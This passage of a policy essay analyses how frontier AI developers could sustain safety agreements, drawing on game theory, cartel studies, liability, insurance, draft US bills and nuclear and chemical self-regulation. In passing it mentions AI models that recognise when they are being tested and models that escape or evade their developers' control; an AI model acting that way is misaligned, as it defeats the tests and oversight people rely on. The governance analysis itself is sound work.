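The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Because the model has no later rounds, auditors or penalties, it can show what an agreement would have to overcome but not how well one would work. Its results do support measures that reduce enmity, such as joint projects, because a developer that can accept a rival's success has less reason to take risks.

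### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help developers cooperate. Three correspond to payoffs in the repeated game: developers gain a lot when everyone complies (a high *C*), gain little by defecting alone (a low *D*), and all suffer if everyone defects (a low *P*). The other two are high trust between developers and low exposure, meaning that a developer loses little if it complies while others defect.

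The repeated-game condition leaves out trust and exposure because it assumes that everyone starts by complying, which a developer cannot be sure of at the first signing. Suppose detection is certain and a developer earns only 2 in a round when it complies and the others do not. With *d* at 0.9, complying earns it 30 more than defecting over the long run if the others comply, and 4 less if they don't. The developer should therefore comply if it thinks there is at least a 12% chance that the others will. With *d* at 0.72, the long-run benefit shrinks to about 4.3 and the developer needs to be 48% confident. If it also lost 10 instead of earning 2 when it alone complied, it would need to be 79% confident.

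A small first step can be useful even if it does little for safety. Developers that begin with an easy duty, such as keeping monitors on, lose little if a rival cheats, and each round of compliance gives them more reason to trust one another to meet harder ones.

Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. Those companies still compete hard on research. AI developers could likewise agree on how carefully to test a model and still compete over how good it is.

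The argument also depends on how much a developer gains by being first. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research, and some economists think they are often in the stronger position. If that is true of AI, *D* is not much larger than *C* and compliance is easier than the illustrative figures suggest. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

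### What cartels show about cheating

Companies that fix prices face the same problem as developers that agree to be careful, and economists have studied them for much longer. Each member of a price-fixing cartel can win customers by secretly charging a little less. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) took it as an axiom that "all agreements whose violation would be profitable to the violator must be enforced". He argued that enforcing them mostly means detecting violations, because rivals will match a price cut once they know about it.

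Stigler concluded that a cartel with weak detection must keep its price close to the competitive one, so that members gain little by cheating. Similar reasoning applies to safety standards in the repeated game. With *d* at 0.72 and *q* at 0.25, developers will comply only if the immediate gain from defecting is at most about 2.6, compared with 6 in the earlier example. That is an upper estimate, because a less demanding standard would probably also do less good, so members would lose less if it collapsed.

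Repeated cheating is easier to catch than a single act, just as hidden work is easier to find when inspectors check more servers. Stigler made the same argument about secret discounts, which a rival is more likely to hear about when more customers receive them. Similarly, a developer is more likely to be caught if it switches off a monitor every night than if it shortens a single test. Stigler also found that the total incentive to cheat grows roughly in proportion to the number of rivals, since a firm that cheats can take customers from all of them.

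A larger group also needs a higher discount factor, *d*, to sustain an agreement. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) sets out the standard condition for *n* identical firms. If a firm that cheats takes the whole market for one round and earns nothing afterwards, *d* must be at least 1 − 1/*n*. That is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five, the number of AI developers that signed the White House Accord.

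### Mistaken accusations

The discussion so far has assumed that only guilty developers are caught. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) asked how a cartel can police itself when demand is uncertain. Members see the market price but not one another's output, and a low price might mean somebody has cheated or just that customers are buying less. In their model, firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all go back to competing for a fixed period, then resume restricting output.

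In Green and Porter's model, no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that. The firms must still start a price war whenever the price falls too low, because otherwise cheating would become profitable. When firms have poor information, these occasional breakdowns are necessary to deter cheating.

Mistakes are even more damaging if the punishment is permanent. With the earlier figures, a *d* of 0.9 and a *q* of 0.25, a defector can expect to lose 9 in future profits to gain 6 now, so developers comply. Suppose that in one round in twenty, developers wrongly conclude that someone defected and the agreement collapses. The expected loss from defecting falls to about 5, which is less than the gain. It falls because the agreement is worth less if it will probably collapse anyway, and because complying no longer protects it as well. AI developers could easily make such mistakes, since a sudden improvement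 in a rival's model could come from skipped tests or from a good idea.

Real cartels are often more forgiving than the cartels in these models. Bernheim and Madsen (2014) point out in *Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels* that members cheat deliberately, and that their partners frequently don't punish them even after finding out.

### How long cartels last

The survey by Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels last about five years on average, though many break up within a year and some survive for decades. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) then examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7.

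These averages may be too high, since investigators are less likely to notice a cartel that collapses within months. Most published estimates suggest that authorities uncover only 10% to 33% of cartels, according to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, so the ones economists can study may be unusual. Still, the record is good evidence that rivals can sometimes keep an agreement.

Cartels seldom broke up mainly because of cheating. Among 50 cartels in 19 industries, the 2006 survey attributes just over a third of the failures to new competitors, about a quarter to disputes over how to share the profits, and fewer than 10% to cheating. Of the 81 later cartels, only six broke up mainly because members cheated. The vitamin B6 cartel ended after Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. Competitors outside an AI agreement could likewise cause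 it to fail, even if every member kept it.

Nearly 80% of the later cartels ended when the authorities intervened, but some of these cases were really defections. A member that confesses first can avoid a fine, and companies choose when to confess. The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc told the European Commission about its cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, when that cartel no longer had much effect on prices, but did not mention another cartel that was still working well.

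How the cartels were organised made a large difference to whether they lasted. About a third of the 81 cartels had a scheme for compensating members whose sales fell short of their agreed share, and these were significantly less likely to break up. In the citric acid cartel, for instance, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy acid the next year from one that had sold less. Levenstein and Suslow also found that cartels that retaliated against cheats were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may not have caused the collapses, since a cartel with more cheating will also have more to punish. But the pattern suggests that an AI agreement should have a way to correct small violations without ending the agreement. A developer that released a model a month early could, for example, hold back its next one by a month.

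Members also need to expect to stay in business long enough to benefit from the agreement. Levenstein and Suslow found that companies close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding, whereas changes in market interest rates had no apparent effect on otherwise stable cartels. A developer that will run out of money in six months has little reason to comply with an agreement whose benefits arrive over five years.

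Unlike price-fixers, who usually have to hide, developers with a lawful safety agreement could openly hire auditors and sign contracts that a court would enforce. But a safety standard costs them money, while a price cartel makes all its members richer. Much of the standard's benefit goes to the public, so *C* may be barely higher than *P* for the developers themselves. If the two are equal, no amount of detection will make compliance worthwhile without outside penalties or rewards. The threat of collapse is also a worse way to enforce a safety agreement, because carrying it out would expose the public to more dangerous models, whereas the collapse of a price cartel lowers prices for customers.

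### How developers have kept their promises

The fullest test of whether developers have kept past promises covers the 2023 White House commitments, which 16 companies had signed by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

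The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. Low scores are what we would expect from the repeated game, because this commitment is expensive to keep and hard for outsiders to check. But a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no sufficient public evidence. A company might have good security and prefer not to reveal it to potential attackers, and some signatories hardly develop models. A high score is also ambiguous, because the company might have done the same things without making a promise.

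Nobody had set up a way to monitor the 2023 commitments, and there was no penalty for breaking them. Under the simplest version of the theory, companies should have ignored them whenever complying was a burden. The average score of 53% suggests that reputation, staff pressure or the usefulness of the commitments themselves can produce some compliance. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, had the six highest scores, though they are also among the companies with the most money and public attention.

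A later assessment by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules, was harsher. The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta all lacked a comprehensive strategy for controlling highly capable systems, according to Mexico Business News' *Major AI Labs Fall Short of Emerging Global Safety Standards* (2025). It judged companies against emerging standards, so a company could do badly without having broken its own commitments.

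Some promises are too vague to test. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), commits the company to stop competing with and start helping a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. This would be a major sacrifice, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it had come, so it could probably avoid ever having to help one.

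Developers keep some specific promises. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October. Anthropic judged the result itself and did not have to delay a product to meet the goal. Giving outside evaluators employee-like access is a more demanding promise. Anthropic has begun to keep it with METR, but OpenAI has so far fallen short of it.

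A more expensive step followed on 30 November, when Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible behaviour also brings rewards, whereas in the simple game a developer that acts alone only loses money. He writes that Anthropic attracts recruits who care about responsible behaviour, and that rivals who lose those recruits become more interested in the same practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

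This is a fair objection to treating *D* as always larger than *C*. But it comes from a chief executive describing his own company, and he grants that competition also drives a race to the bottom. A developer that pauses releases can also keep training models and using them internally. After a few days, nobody can say how long Anthropic will accept the cost of pausing if its rivals keep releasing.

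### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety frameworks also make their commitments depend on what competitors do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework says that Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones, because one company's precautions do little for society if the rest of the industry lacks them.

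Anthropic included a similar exit in October 2024, reasoning that it would add little to the danger if a rival was already creating it. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. The third version, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what rivals did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors were racing ahead.

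Critics can reasonably call this breaking a promise, since the point of the original commitment was that it did not depend on anyone else. But Kaplan's reasoning is to be expected given the race problem, and a developer that explains this openly is easier to deal with than one that quietly stops complying. Anthropic also publishes a marked-up comparison with each new version, which matters because three versions took effect in the ten weeks to 8 July 2026.

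In the repeated game, developers comply because each will stop if another defects, and conditional promises put that threat in writing. Their weakness is that each developer decides for itself whether a rival has fallen short. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard because it wrongly concluded that Google had dropped one, Google could cite that decision to relax its own, and both would have followed their frameworks.

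A common standard could still let a developer relax a safeguard that a rival has dropped, but only after an auditor confirms this, and only until the rival complies again. Each developer would keep some protection against being the only one to comply, and a false rumour would be much less likely to make the whole agreement collapse.

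## Adding penalties and rewards from outside the group

A fine or a lost contract penalizes only the developer that breaks an agreement, whereas the agreement's collapse would also expose the public to more dangerous models.

Miles Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, divides the governance of frontier AI into three parts: standards for safety and security, incentives to follow them, and evidence that developers do. Each part depends on the others. A regulator can't fine a company for breaking a rule if the rule is too vague to enforce or if there is no evidence of a violation. Incentives also affect evidence, because a company that expects a heavy fine for every mistake it reports has a reason to stop looking for mistakes. Brundage would therefore like a federal law that fines violations of specific standards but also encourages honest reporting. He also wants insurers, investors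 and buyers to apply pressure, partly so that the system does not depend on a single regulator that the industry might capture.

An auditor has read the logs and reported the developer that cut its cyberattack test to a tenth of the running time the sample clause requires. Before the developer loses anything, several more steps must follow, which depend on the penalty.

### Fines

To impose a fine, a regulator has to accept the auditor's finding, show that the developer broke a binding rule, and defend the decision in court. The case would fail at the second step if the rule came from the White House Accord, which has no penalties. In California, the case would depend on whether the developer had promised the full running time in its own framework. A court case can also take years, by which time the developer has replaced the model.

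The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, proposed much larger fines than the state laws allow. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the July version allowed civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation for each day that a developer defied an emergency order. Even these fines might not deter a developer whose model brings in $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day, because its daily revenue would still exceed the fine for a single violation. Its executives would find it harder to ignore the bill's criminal penalties of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

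### Liability for harm

Liability makes a developer pay the people it harms. The payment grows with the damage, so in principle the developer bears costs that would otherwise fall on others, and no official has to decide in advance which precautions are worthwhile. The developer would pay nothing for the shortened test unless an accident followed, in which case the auditor's report would help victims show that the developer had been careless.

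But victims first have to know whom to sue. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it when it disclosed the July break-in, and a less forthcoming company than OpenAI might never have told it. Victims may then have to prove fault, which is difficult when no employee ordered or expected the attack. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A House Democrat had already proposed a separate draft to make it easier to sue AI developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

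The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one blueprint for regulation, says that liability for severe harm would attach consequences to the blueprint's other duties, but that the blueprint states liability only as a principle. The effect of liability would depend heavily on details such as whether a developer that met the standard could still be sued. A full safe harbour from such suits would reward compliance, but it would also remove the reason to take any precaution that the standard omits.

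Liability is weakest against the largest accidents, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" against claims beyond that point. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and each year runs a 1-in-500 risk of an accident that would do $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $400 million a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $40 million. Halving the risk would reduce the expected damage by $200 million a year and the developer's expected loss by $20 million. If a precaution that did this cost $60 million a year, a developer that considered only its own losses would skip it.

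### When insurance makes developers safer

If the law required that developer to insure against the full $200 billion, the premium would have to be at least $400 million a year to cover expected claims. An insurer that could verify the precaution might halve the premium, which would make the $60 million worth spending. But if the insurer couldn't verify it, taking the precaution wouldn't lower the premium. The developer would then have even less reason to take it than when it was uninsured and stood to lose its own $20 billion. Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard.

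In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer but did not fund the research. Trout first looks for whatever already makes companies too careless, such as being judgment-proof, racing against competitors, expecting a government bailout or being overconfident. If none of these is present, insurers have little carelessness to correct.

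The second step is to ask whether insurers would correct the problem. They can make policyholders pay part of each loss, charge riskier companies more, carry out inspections, require certain precautions and refuse claims from policyholders that broke the terms. They can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws. But critics have collected many cases in which insurers did the opposite of what a regulator would want. Some charged too little to win market share, and others encouraged policyholders to comply only on paper or hide information.

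Trout sees the most potential for insurance to improve safety where a catastrophe could strike outsiders. Trout sees much less where the risks are small or the victims are the company's own customers, who already punish unsafe products by going elsewhere. Frontier AI poses catastrophic risks to outsiders, and Trout finds several reasons its developers may do too little to prevent them. Safety research has high upfront costs and benefits rivals, who can copy it. Developers are competing for market share, and many founders are overconfident. A disaster comparable to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, so no single developer has enough reason to prevent one.

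Ordinary insurance policies typically exclude catastrophes of this kind, and Trout doubts that a suitable market will develop by itself. Trout therefore proposes a law requiring a few major developers to carry insurance that covers only catastrophic risks and has high limits, arguing that a broad mandate with low limits would be less effective. The law should also encourage one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, and ban "pure captives".

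A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders. If one developer caused a disaster, the others would help pay for it, so each would have a reason to insist that the rest were careful. If it were the only insurer, the mutual would also have no competitor to undercut. A pure captive insurer belongs to the one company it insures, so nobody outside that company has money at stake.

Under this scheme, the mutual could respond to the shortened test within weeks by raising the developer's premium or threatening to withdraw its cover. A developer without cover would be breaking the law, so the threat would be serious if the government enforced the mandate.

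The premium is harder to get right. Insurers have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate it, and if models recognise when they are being tested, careful and careless developers may be charged similar premiums. Brundage is not convinced that cyber insurance, a somewhat older market, has been a great success. The mutual would also need enough money to pay a very large claim, and the disaster that led to the claim might drive away its other members' customers at the same time.

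The mutual's owners would also be competitors, so they could keep a newcomer out by charging it high premiums or refusing to insure it, much as the coach companies in the earlier example could with their inspection. A mandate should therefore require the mutual to insure any developer that meets published conditions, and let a regulator overturn its refusals.

### Buyers, investors and staff

A government can write the standard into its own contracts. A contracting officer who read about the shortened test would then have grounds to suspend the developer's contract. A developer that earned $1 billion of its $50 billion annual revenue from the government would, if it lost that business, lose a thousand times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. But there are so few frontier suppliers that an agency may need the model more than the developer needs the agency's business. Officials will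 be tempted to waive the clause for urgent work, especially in defence. Requiring agencies to publish every waiver, with reasons, would make this harder to do quietly. Contract terms also give the government no leverage over developers that don't sell to it.

Private customers can write similar clauses. A bank will care whether a model might leak the bank's data, but has much less reason to care whether it might break into somebody else's systems. Customer pressure is therefore weakest for risks to outsiders, which are the main risks a baseline standard addresses. Brundage suggests publishing scorecards for consumers, which would at least help buyers who care about those risks.

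Investors have more influence over a company that must keep raising money for chips. Brundage lists investor checks before large investments and loans as a possible incentive. For example, a lender could require a clean audit before each payment. But investors also profit from an early release, and the most they can lose is the money they put in. An investor with stakes in several developers has a stronger reason to object, because a disaster at one could reduce the value of all of them.

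Staff may know about the shortened test on the day it happens, long before an auditor sees the logs. They can object, resign or report it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (October 2026) links to its account of David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, where he says he led the writing of launch safety reports. Robinson argued in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken". A resignation hurts a developer if the person is hard to replace or others follow, but it also removes somebody who might have objected the next time. Employees who own shares can lose money by speaking out. Brundage recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and points out that bounties for reporting violations have worked in finance. A bounty paid out of the resulting fine would give an employee a reason to come forward with the evidence a regulator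 needs to impose it.

### Power to block a release

A delay can cost a developer far more than a fine. If its next model would add $10 billion a year in revenue, each month of delay costs over $800 million, without a court having to set the amount. In June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Amodei proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory testing by a qualified third party and a government power to block or reverse a release. He wanted that power limited to the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

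A government can require a licence, so that nobody releases a model until an official approves it, or it can allow releases by default and order a halt when it finds a danger. If the agency is slow, a licence requirement delays the developer, while the halt approach leaves the public using a possibly dangerous model in the meantime. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to pass an assessment before release will be effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also suggests that, with only about five developers to assess, the government might do the work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

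By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals, none of which had become law. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. On 16 October, Politico published a fourth proposal, which Anthropic had circulated privately.

| Proposal | Who tests | What can stop a release | Stronger state laws |
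|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | A government block, but no binding federal safety standards | Stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Lack of approval, which every advanced model needs before release | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside each developer | Failure to meet government standards, or a block by the Commerce Secretary | Stay in force |
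| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A federal court order that Commerce requests | Some lapse |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills in Congress. Its evaluators would test models before developers used them internally as well as before release, and it is the only bill with sponsors from both parties. One sponsor, Representative Sara Jacobs, said that Americans' safety should not depend on "a company's promise", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, and developers could release several generations of models in that time.

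Hashim and colleagues write that the licences in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A law would make the process more predictable. The White House's AI task force can currently set a deadline of 31 December for developers to hire outside safety auditors, but a later administration could drop the demand.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its July version required developers to report a model that escaped their control even if it did no damage, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, but let the government intervene only over much larger dangers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the test for an emergency order as a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have led to a report but no order.

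### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft sets a similarly high bar and adds a role for a court. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk that meets California's thresholds of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Bot Mutiny, summarising Politico, notes that none of the summer's reported incidents appears to have reached those levels.

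Evaluators would have to tell Commerce about such a risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment, so one who noticed the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment would not have to report it until the end. Commerce would then have to build its own case and take it to a federal judge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the judge would decide "without deference" to either Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

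The draft's weakest part might be its evaluators. Amodei's June essay proposed private evaluators that the government would authorise and inspect, but the draft lets evaluators certify themselves and gives Commerce no power to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The Gujarat trial is good reason to believe him. The draft forbids payments that depend on an evaluation's result, but a developer that dislikes a result could still hire a different evaluator next time.

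Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on companies' security, and with ways of handling failures of containment and automated research, which the July FRONTIER Act lacked. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that after the criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

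### Objections to an official veto

Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) also signed, they asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards, to require independent audits, and to let states keep the right to go further. They argued that developers have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

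One argument against giving officials a veto is that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well, as Amodei acknowledges. He also acknowledges that early rules can impose pointless work while missing the main danger. Wrongly blocking a model does harm too, for instance by delaying a tool that would have helped defenders find software flaws. Embedded government evaluators would reduce the lack of information, but they would not remove the harm done when a model is wrongly blocked.

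Officials may also abuse the power. An administration could use a vague safety power to punish a company that had annoyed it or to help a friendly rival. Over the summer of 2026, export controls shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models after what Politico described as "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and executives. That experience may explain why Anthropic's draft sends every block to a judge and forbids any other agency to suspend a model. The risk of abuse is greater if several agencies hold the power. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes another bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

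But requiring a judge's permission first works poorly in an emergency, since a model could do a great deal of damage while lawyers prepared their case. The July FRONTIER Act offered a better compromise. Commerce could act at once on written findings, but a provisional order would lapse after about 45 days, and a final order would generally last no more than 90 days unless Commerce renewed it. Courts would have to hear cases quickly. For routine approvals, where there is more time, the regulator could publish its test limits in advance and apply them to every developer. A company refused a licence could then show a court that a rival with the same scores had received one.

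## Choosing a body to run the standard

A baseline standard creates a lot of routine work. Somebody has to revise the test set and keep its questions secret, assign auditors, collect fees, read logs, and decide whether a developer that cut a test short has since repeated it properly. Four kinds of body could take this on:

- a trade association, which the developers own and run;
- a self-regulating body, which the industry pays for and a public regulator supervises;
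- private verifiers that a government licenses;
- a government agency.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American regimes that make companies protect themselves against theft and attack, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a regime needs four elements: a body with enough authority, money and expertise; clear requirements; a way to verify compliance; and a way to enforce it. Fewer companies complied where one of these was weak. They then sketched four regimes for frontier AI and judged how much security each would achieve.

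| Regime | Who runs it | Checks | Sanctions | Expected security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Inspections, audits and government attempts to break in | Graduated penalties, suspension of operations | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | The General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing | Outside audits and regular scans for weaknesses | Loss of authorisation | Medium |
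| Industry certification | An industry consortium | Outside audits and regular scans for weaknesses | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer | None in common | None | Low |

They also expect the more secure regimes to burden developers more. These are informed judgements about regimes that don't exist yet, and they cover security rather than safety as a whole. Other industries have used similar arrangements for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

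### Trade associations

The American Petroleum Institute writes technical standards for oil drilling and also lobbies for the industry. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that the lobbying had compromised the standards. An industry representative told the commission that the standards were increasingly set at the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could already reach. The Interior Department had relied on the standards when writing its own rules, so their weaknesses ended up in federal regulation.

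The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme gives better evidence, because researchers could compare members with non-members. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched the American programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but it had never done so when King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

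King and Lenox used emissions that plants had to report to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They worked in three steps:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. A pound of arsenic, for instance, counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.
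2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored every plant by how far it was above or below that level.
3. They averaged the scores of each company's plants and compared how quickly members and non-members improved from year to year.

Companies that polluted heavily for their size and type of product were more likely to join the programme. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main estimates they improved more slowly. The difference was not significant in a stricter comparison based on changes within the same company, so King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the programme had slowed its members' improvement. They also acknowledged that members might have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members.

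Over the same period, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Anyone who looked only at members would have seen a large improvement and might have credited the programme. A trade association for AI could easily make the same mistake, since developers' testing will probably improve whether or not they join one.

Other estimates, for 1988 to 2001, were designed to correct for which companies chose to join. They suggest that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants but had fewer accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If so, a voluntary AI body would do more to stop developers from losing their model weights than to stop their agents from breaking into other people's computers.

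The programme may also have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other chemical companies more after a major crisis, and less after the industry began to regulate itself. Together with the emissions results, this suggests that an industry body can reassure investors without making its members much cleaner.

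### What outside certification added

By the early 2000s the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, had reasons to change the programme. Quality Digest reported in 2006 that performance had levelled off in some areas and that outsiders were calling for independent oversight. Regulations had also expanded, so the share of Responsible Care that went beyond what they required fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% in 2002.

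From 2005, members had to be certified by an outside party. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on average emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

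These results do not rule out that certification had some effect, particularly on accidents, which are so rare that a small improvement would be hard to detect. But they give little reason to hope that an outside check can make up for a weak standard. An auditor can confirm that a company has a waste-reduction plan even if the plan reduces little waste. Similarly, an AI auditor could certify that a developer has a process for dealing with dangerous test results even if that process lets the developer release almost anything.

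In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King has since listed what more successful programmes have in common: impartial evaluation, a forum for revising the rules, and pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. The nuclear industry has had all of these.

### Inspection by peers in nuclear power

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They feared that an accident at any plant would threaten every other plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, enforces the legal minimum, while INPO holds its members to higher standards. The oil spill commission described how this worked in 2011:

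1. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years, spending two weeks on its data and two weeks at the plant. About a third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third worked for other power companies and came for that inspection only.
2. INPO graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.
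3. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.
4. The industry's mutual insurer saw the grades and charged well-graded sites less. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none had ever tried.
5. INPO told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants.

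INPO has since added continuous monitoring of plant data and, between full reviews, now sends smaller teams to plants that perform well. Its section of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026, puts its budget at about $110 million and its staff at about 375, including people on loan. INPO expected to borrow another 650 people for short visits in 2025. It also matches industry salaries, which a government agency can rarely do.

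The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows what INPO can do and how long it can take. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including staff asleep at work. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but the plant kept running until the government regulator, the NRC, ordered it to shut down in 1987. When the owner submitted a plan for restarting, an INPO panel condemned it so strongly that several of the executives responsible lost their jobs.

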